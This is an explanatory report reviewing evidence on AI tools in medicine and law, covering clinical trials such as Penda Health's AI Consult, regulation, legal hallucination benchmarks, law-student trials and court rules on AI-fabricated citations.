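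*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, UCSF CODEX's commentary on both the ChatGPT Health test and Bean and colleagues' study, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage at present. The evidence supports that advice for deciding whether something is an emergency. It is less relevant to other uses, such as having a chatbot explain a diagnosis a doctor has already made.

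### Trials in real clinics

Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI showed a similar pattern. This happened even though doctors should be better than the public at describing symptoms and spotting bad suggestions. Researchers therefore have to test a model in real clinics to find out whether it helps there.

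Models can save time. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which 2,069 patients at two health centres saw one of 111 specialists. Some of them first talked to a chatbot called PreA, which took their history and wrote a report for the specialist. Their consultations averaged 3.14 minutes, against 4.41 for patients who had not used it, and specialists rated the coordination of their care much higher. Patients who used PreA alone did as well on these measures as those helped by staff. But the trial measured the process of care. Saving 76 seconds is a benefit only if the specialist doesn't miss anything, and these figures can't show whether that was the case.

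Staff approval is an even weaker guide. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a model. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients and reported high satisfaction, according to *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* Neither fact shows that the new prescriptions were better. The study therefore had physicians at the clinics examine the same patients and judge both versions of the plan without knowing which was which, and it included laboratory tests for common conditions. Physicians who have examined a patient can judge a plan much better than experts who only read the notes afterwards.

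### The Penda Health trial

The most informative trial so far took place at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied AI Consult, a tool in which GPT-4o read a clinician's notes during the visit and commented on the diagnosis and treatment (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult. The trial randomly assigned 52 of them to use the tool and 51 to work without it. Between April and July 2025, the two groups saw 9,691 participating patients.

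An earlier study of almost 40,000 visits to Penda clinics gave reason to expect a benefit. Independent physicians rated a sample of those visits and found that clinicians with an almost identical tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The new trial measured patient outcomes, and its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

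Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. These raw figures are misleading because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 of 675 patients were in the group without AI, while at another, 1,088 of 1,489 were in the AI group. After allowing for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, that is between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

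So the trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but it had too few patients to rule out a small one. By the usual formula for comparing two error rates, detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 patients in each group, and the trial had about 4,700. The number needed is higher still, because outcomes for patients of the same clinician are not independent.

The notes improved much more clearly than the patients' health. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI, and the treatment plan showed a similar gain. These gains may partly reflect improvements in care that were too slight to show up in patients' health within two weeks, and partly better writing, because a tool that comments on notes can make the same care look more thorough. Antibiotic prescribing for fever, where improvement would have mattered,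 did not change.

How clinicians used the advice may explain part of the result. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert. They rated 91.8% of its outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought the decision whether to follow it was justified in just 28.4%. As with Bean and colleagues' participants, much of the model's correct output was not reflected in the final decision.

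Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe but warn that the trial was not designed to detect rare, severe harm. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious events, including six deaths, to the tool. Even if the reviewers were right every time, the rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1 in 1,600 patients, by the rule of three. Detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

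Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so the tool might help more at a weaker clinic. GPT-4o is also several generations old. Both are reasons to run another trial.

### A narrow system with stronger evidence

A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening is an example of firmer evidence. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* on about 106,000 women whose mammograms were read either by two radiologists or by radiologists with AI support. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Earlier results had shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers found between screenings, which screening is meant to prevent, were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

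The mammography trial was more than ten times the size of Penda's, and its question was easier to answer. A mammography system does one job on one kind of image, and every woman either turns out to have cancer or doesn't. Penda's tool had to comment on fevers, rashes, injuries and coughs in infants and adults, and no single outcome shows whether it did that well. Medical Economics gives another example of how much a narrow task helps. In a 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. A hospital could get evidence of this quality for a language model by testing it on one use, such as checking doses in discharge letters.

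### What regulators ask for

Regulators decide whether software is a medical device mostly by its intended purpose. In Britain, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices, software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment is a device and needs evidence of safety and performance. A general chatbot usually isn't a medical device, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

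The United States takes a similar approach but exempts some software for professionals. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program that recommends treatment to a doctor can fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Programs that analyse scans or advise patients directly don't qualify. The exemption is based on the assumption that a doctor who can check the advice will use it well, and the Penda alerts are a reason to doubt that.

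The FDA has authorized many AI devices for single tasks, such as flagging a suspected stroke on a scan. In October 2023 it stated that no device it had authorized was powered by a large language model. That statement is three years old, so a hospital considering such a product should check whether it is on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices and, if so, what the authorization covers.

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which handle text, images and other data, is advisory. It recommends that governments require independent audits of these models after release if they are used on a large scale. Such audits would suit the models better than a single test before sale, because providers change them so often.

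### Where there is no doctor

The argument for using these tools before the evidence is complete is strongest in places with few doctors. Agweyu and colleagues write that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. At Penda, the model cost about four cents per patient, and lower spending on antibiotics saved about 15 cents. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer the infant, who she said would otherwise have gone home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

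On this view, requiring the evidence that a London hospital would want leaves patients in Nairobi without help in the meantime, and the delay harms some of them. Models should be compared with the care people actually get. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who reached a clinic, so better decisions there could save many lives.

This is a good argument for tools like AI Consult, which work alongside a trained clinician who can ignore them, but a much weaker one for giving patients a chatbot in place of a clinician. The officer in Nairobi heard the murmur with a stethoscope, and a parent typing symptoms into a phone could not have reported it. Bean and colleagues' participants also did no better with a chatbot than with a search engine, which many people without a doctor already have. A patient alone is less likely than a clinician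 to notice when a model's advice is unsafe. Models are also trained mostly on text written in richer countries, where different diseases are common and a referral is easier to arrange.

Testing can be practical even where doctors are scarce. Penda's clinics enrolled nearly 10,000 patients in less than three months. A health ministry that wants to use such a tool now could introduce it at some clinics immediately and at others later, choose the order at random, and compare patients' outcomes to find out whether it helps.

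## The evidence in law

Medical trials have begun to measure what happens to patients, but the main trials of legal AI have measured how well law students write memos and letters. These trials therefore can't show whether clients win more cases or keep their homes. Most of the other evidence on legal AI comes from tests of models' answers and from court decisions about faulty filings.

### What counts as an error

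The best-known error is an invented case. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, lists four kinds of mistake and what can catch each one:

| Mistake | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | A case that doesn't exist | Looking it up in a database |
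| Misstated case | A real case that doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully |
| Bad law | A real case that a court has since overturned | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case |
| Weak argument | A needless concession or a dropped argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Looking up citations catches only the first kind of mistake, because the other three can involve real cases. Weak arguments are the hardest to spot. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments that earlier filings had made.

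In *Position* (2026), Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a stricter standard, which they call legal warrant. They would check each important claim in an answer against the authority cited for it. The claim is warranted if that authority:

1. exists;
2. supports the claim;
3. applies in the relevant jurisdiction and to the facts;
4. is current on the date in question; and
5. has the legal status the answer gives it, so that a judge's dissent, for example, doesn't pass for binding law.

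In the main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A system answers yes and cites a real rule of appellate procedure that sets a 30-day limit. But another part of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the 30-day limit doesn't apply to this case. A person who asked on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file.

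Taranukhin and Shwartz also score whether the system was right to answer, ask for missing facts, correct a false assumption or decline, so a system can't get a good score by refusing everything. A system that states an unsupported deadline as settled law gets zero on this part of the score. An argument that loses in court can still be warranted if it describes current law accurately and presents any proposed change as an argument.

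The researchers have so far tried the method on only 18 answers, which they wrote themselves, to six questions. The trial shows that warrant can separate good answers from bad ones that cite real sources, but it doesn't measure how often actual products fail. The standard is also less useful for catching missed arguments, since a brief that omits the client's best defence may contain only warranted claims.

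### Error rates in tests

The most often quoted error rates come from two Stanford studies, both summarized in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). In one, Dahl and colleagues tested general chatbots from 2023 on more than 800,000 legal questions with checkable answers. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of them, GPT-3.5 on 69% and Llama 2 on 88%. The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on details of district court cases, and how confident they sounded was unrelated to whether they were right.

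In May 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. Vendors had advertised these tools as avoiding hallucinations, or even as free of them. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of queries and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4. These figures include answers that misdescribed real cases. GPT-4's rate was lower than in the first study, but the questions were different, so this isn't evidence of improvement.

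By July 2025, specialized tools no longer had a clear lead. Vals AI, which evaluates AI products, found that three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) answered 78% to 81% of questions accurately, compared with 80% for ChatGPT with web search and 69% for lawyers. The results do not cover Lexis or Westlaw. Accuracy fell by 14 points on questions that required a survey of all 50 states. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that Westlaw promotes its AI for such surveys and promises "current and thorough findings". A law firm should ask for test results on these surveys before relying on that promise.

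In the most detailed recent study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli built eight systems by combining two search methods with four language models. They asked the systems 317 questions about the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. The table shows the percentage of answers from the two OpenAI models that contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim.

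| Model and search method | GDPR | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with BM25 (matches words) | 30.9 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4 with E5 (matches meaning) | 20.1 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 with BM25 | 20.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5 with E5 | 36.2 | 22.0 |

GPT-4 did better with the E5 retriever and GPT-5 with BM25, so a company that upgrades its product's model without testing the new combination could make the product worse. The weakest systems, built on a small Llama model, made errors in nearly half their answers.

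Long answers also give a system more chances to go wrong. With BM25 retrieval, only 1.5% of GPT-5's claims about the GDPR were faulty, but its answers contained about 18 claims on average. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers of that length would contain at least one faulty claim, close to the 20% that Das and colleagues found.

Their rates are only approximate, however. A stricter reported rate is supposed to count only contradicted claims, so it should never exceed the ordinary rate. But for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the stricter rate is 16.6%, twice the ordinary one. The two calculations evidently differ in a way their definitions don't explain.

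Invented citations have become rare in some settings. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law without letting them look anything up. The 13 proprietary models invented almost no statute citations, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, invented 19.2% of the sections it cited. Extra legal training cut one open model's rate only from 14.9% to 11.1%.

That result may not carry over to case law. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) checked every law and precedent that three older models cited in exam essays. They found that 14.8% of the references to laws were invented or wrong, compared with 66.9% of the references to precedents. Newer models don't always do better with citations. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

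These tests counted different things, so their figures don't form a single trend:

| Tested or published | Systems | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 models | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 | Hallucinated answer | 58–88% |
| May 2024 | Lexis+ AI, Westlaw | Invented or misdescribed authority, or an unsupported answer | 17–33% |
| July 2025 | Three legal tools, ChatGPT with search | Inaccurate answer | 19–22% |
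| August 2026 | Eight retrieval systems | At least one faulty claim in an answer | 8–48% |
| November 2026 | 13 proprietary models | Citation of a Thai law or section that doesn't exist | About 0% |

The last row covers only the first of the five conditions for legal warrant. A model that never invents a statute may still cite one that doesn't apply. Researchers have started to build tests for this problem. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), for example, uses briefs filed in New York's highest court to test whether software can detect claims that the cited sources don't support.

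### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial, in which some law students were given GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks. The students worked much faster, but graders who didn't know who had used AI found only small and inconsistent improvements in quality. Where GPT-4 did help, the weakest students gained most.

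*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer tools: Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model without retrieval. Each of 127 students did two tasks with each tool and two without AI, with the combinations assigned at random. The table uses figures from the 2025 draft, reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

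| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, on the four tasks that improved | Baseline | 8–15% higher | 10–28% higher |
| Time, on the five tasks that got faster | Baseline | 14–37% less | 12–28% less |
| Hallucinations in all the work submitted | About the same as with Vincent AI | 3 | 11 |

The published version reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. Quality improved mostly in clarity, organization and professionalism. The o1-preview model also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks, but the evidence was mixed on whether either tool made the work more accurate. Neither tool improved work on the one contract-drafting task, a non-disclosure agreement.

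The hallucination counts are too small to rank the tools with confidence. Students handed in about 254 pieces of work with each tool, and the hallucinations split 11 to 3. If both tools were equally prone to hallucinations, a split at least that uneven would happen about 6% of the time, and more often if several hallucinations came from the same memo. The result is consistent with retrieval reducing fabrication, as Magesh and colleagues also found. Both tools date from 2024, and many current products combine retrieval with reasoning.

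Another worry is that lawyers who let AI do the reading won't learn the law themselves. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (April 2026) with about 100 law students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes four steps:

1. Students had 75 minutes to combine five sources on an unfamiliar area of property law into a memo. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI.
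2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions from memory.
3. Everyone applied the law to a client's problem without AI, but with their first memo in front of them.
4. Everyone spent 20 minutes revising that second piece of work with Gemini.

Students who used AI in the first step of a study wrote memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also did better on a client's problem and no worse on questions answered from memory, where the researchers had expected them to do worse.

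Minnesota Law suggests that early use of AI strengthened the students' independent reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the AI group had better memos to work from in the third step, so they could have done better without having learned more. The questions students answered from memory are a cleaner test of learning. They showed no harm, but six questions are too few to detect a small loss, and a single session can't show what years of relying on AI would do.

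In the last step, weak drafts often improved, while some strong ones got worse. AI may have replaced careful thinking with something more average. But some of this would happen without AI, because graders marked some of the highest-scoring drafts too generously, and those scores tend to fall on a second marking. Since both groups revised with AI, the trial can't separate the two effects.

### Fabricated citations in court

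The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain AI hallucinations. It listed 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

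Counts like these can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. If 400 decisions in a quarter came from 40,000 AI-assisted filings, the rate would be 1%, but if they came from 4 million, it would be 0.01%. The number of errors is also uncertain, because Charlotin includes a case only if a court addressed the problem in a decision. The database therefore misses fabrications that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

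Even the trend is hard to interpret without knowing how many filings used AI. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal complaints in which detection software flagged about 1% as containing AI-written text in 2023 and 18% in 2026. With 18 times as much AI use, fabricated citations could have increased tenfold while the rate per AI-assisted filing nearly halved. The recent fall in cases is more encouraging, since AI use has probably not fallen. But the fall is mostly in errors that are easy to detect, and misapplied real precedents may be replacing them.

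Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, though Hicks puts the number involving lawyers at more than 800. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the law firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Large firms may check more carefully or have better tools, but we can't tell whether small firms make more mistakes without knowing what share of all court filings they submit. The same applies to people without lawyers, who take part in a large share of civil cases.

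Specialized tools don't remove the danger. Of the 34 cases in which Pfefferkorn could identify the tool, 18 involved ChatGPT and 6 involved Westlaw products. Another LLRX article describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel in April 2026.

Invented cases can also get past a judge. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial court relied on cases that didn't exist when it refused to reopen a divorce. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the court's order, which would have stood if the wife had not appealed. In June 2025 an appeals court sent the case back and imposed a $2,500 penalty.

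### How courts came to accept automated document review

Courts already accept machine judgement in discovery (eDiscovery when the files are electronic), the pre-trial process in which each side may have to hand over relevant documents from millions of emails and files. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or not, and software learns to sort the rest.

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a federal magistrate judge in New York approved this method for about three million emails. Under the protocol, lawyers would label a random sample of 2,399 documents and train the software over several rounds. They would then read another 2,399 documents chosen at random from those the software had rejected. A sample of that size estimates a percentage to within about two percentage points, with 95% confidence.

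The two main measures are recall, the share of all relevant documents that the software finds, and precision, the share of its selections that are relevant. Suppose it selects 100,000 documents from a million, and 80,000 of them are relevant. Lawyers read a sample of 2,400 of the 900,000 rejected documents and find that 24, or 1%, are relevant. The software has therefore missed about 9,000 relevant documents, and its recall is 80,000 / 89,000, or about 90%. Given sampling error, the true figure is probably between 86% and 93%. Both sides can then use this estimate to argue about whether the search was good enough.

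Williams argues that the methods used in discovery don't apply to AI-written legal documents. Discovery involves a fixed collection in which every document is either relevant or not, whereas a brief is a single piece of writing, not a sample from a larger collection.

A firm can sample its research questions over a year and estimate how often a tool answers them correctly. This estimate doesn't show whether an individual brief is correct, just as 90% recall in document review doesn't show whether the software sorted a particular email correctly. Because published case law is finite, experts can also list the controlling cases on a question and count how many the tool finds.

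### Testing research, advice and judging

A similar protocol for legal research could work as follows:

1. Draw questions at random from those that lawyers in one jurisdiction actually ask.
2. Have experts research each one without seeing the tool's answer, and list the controlling authorities.
3. Measure what share of the tool's important claims are warranted, which corresponds to precision.
4. Measure what share of the listed authorities it finds, which corresponds to recall.
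5. Record serious errors separately, and repeat the test when the model, search method or database changes.

The fourth step would catch some of the omissions that citation checks miss. Experts will sometimes disagree about which law controls a question, so the protocol also needs a way to mark the law as unsettled. The work is expensive because, by the rule of three, ruling out a serious error rate above 1% takes about 300 answers with no serious errors. Vendors or bar associations could share that cost, but a solo lawyer could hardly afford it.

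Testing advice for people without lawyers requires different questions. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that legal benchmarks use facts that experts have already selected and ordered. People representing themselves often omit important facts, bury them in a long story or start from a mistaken idea of the law. In one study they cite, models filled in missing information without saying so 41.1% of the time. Das and colleagues also found more errors on questions written from the viewpoint of citizens and civil officers than on those from legal experts, and models had particular trouble with questions based on false premises.

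Chatbots' medical knowledge often failed to reach the people who used them, and the same could easily happen in law. A useful test would therefore let people describe their legal problem in their own words and measure what they do next, such as whether a tenant files the right form on time. It would also need to compare the tool with the help people would otherwise get. About three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer. Many of these people have no one else to ask, so a tool that makes some errors could still leave them better off. But they are less able than lawyers to notice the errors, and someone can lose their home by missing a single deadline. A trial could randomly give some tenants the tool and others the court's usual self-help materials, then compare how many avoid eviction.

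Deciding cases is the hardest use to test, because many disputes have no agreed right answer. Scoring a system by its agreement with past rulings would reward it for repeating judges' mistakes, and reversals on appeal reveal errors only in cases that someone appeals. Testers could measure parts of the work, such as whether a summary omits evidence or whether a draft ruling changes when only the parties' names are changed. But passing those tests wouldn't settle whether a machine should decide a case, since the losing party is entitled to reasons from someone who is accountable for them.

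In a survey that Williams cites, more than 60% of 112 federal judges reported using at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research. New York's interim court policy lets judges delegate drafting to AI but not judgement, and it calls general-purpose AI unsuitable for legal research and writing. Approval under the policy means that a tool is technologically safe to use, but doesn't establish its accuracy at a particular task. The EU's requirements for high-risk AI will apply to some uses in courts from December 2027.

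### Current rules

In the United States, lawyers remain responsible for what they file, whichever tool they use. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises them to understand a tool's capabilities and limits, and to check its output as much as the tool and the task require. They may check a tool's output less if earlier testing of the tool gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". This is sensible in principle, but few lawyers have such tests. Williams notes that New York's state bar association has acknowledged the lack of independent benchmarks.

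New York's courts adopted a policy in March 2026, effective June 1, that permits AI and offers a model rule for individual judges to adopt. Where a judge adopts it, lawyers and people representing themselves must carefully review any AI-assisted work they file and make sure it contains no fabricated cases or statutes. Their signature certifies that they did so.

California requires its courts to adopt generative AI policies that address hallucinated output, according to *Commit or Abstain?*. Its state bar has proposed an amendment that would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Elsewhere, some courts prohibit AI, while others require filers to certify that they have checked their briefs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. People representing themselves aren't bound by lawyers' ethics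 rules, but judges can still sanction them.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply when a party offers a machine's output, such as a program's estimate of a car's speed from a video, as evidence about the facts of a case without an expert witness. If the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony, the output would have to meet the same standard: sufficient data, reliable methods, and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments.

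The federal judiciary published proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed in February 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the usual rule-making timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. It would not cover AI-written briefs or legal research, because those are arguments about the law rather than evidence of what happened.
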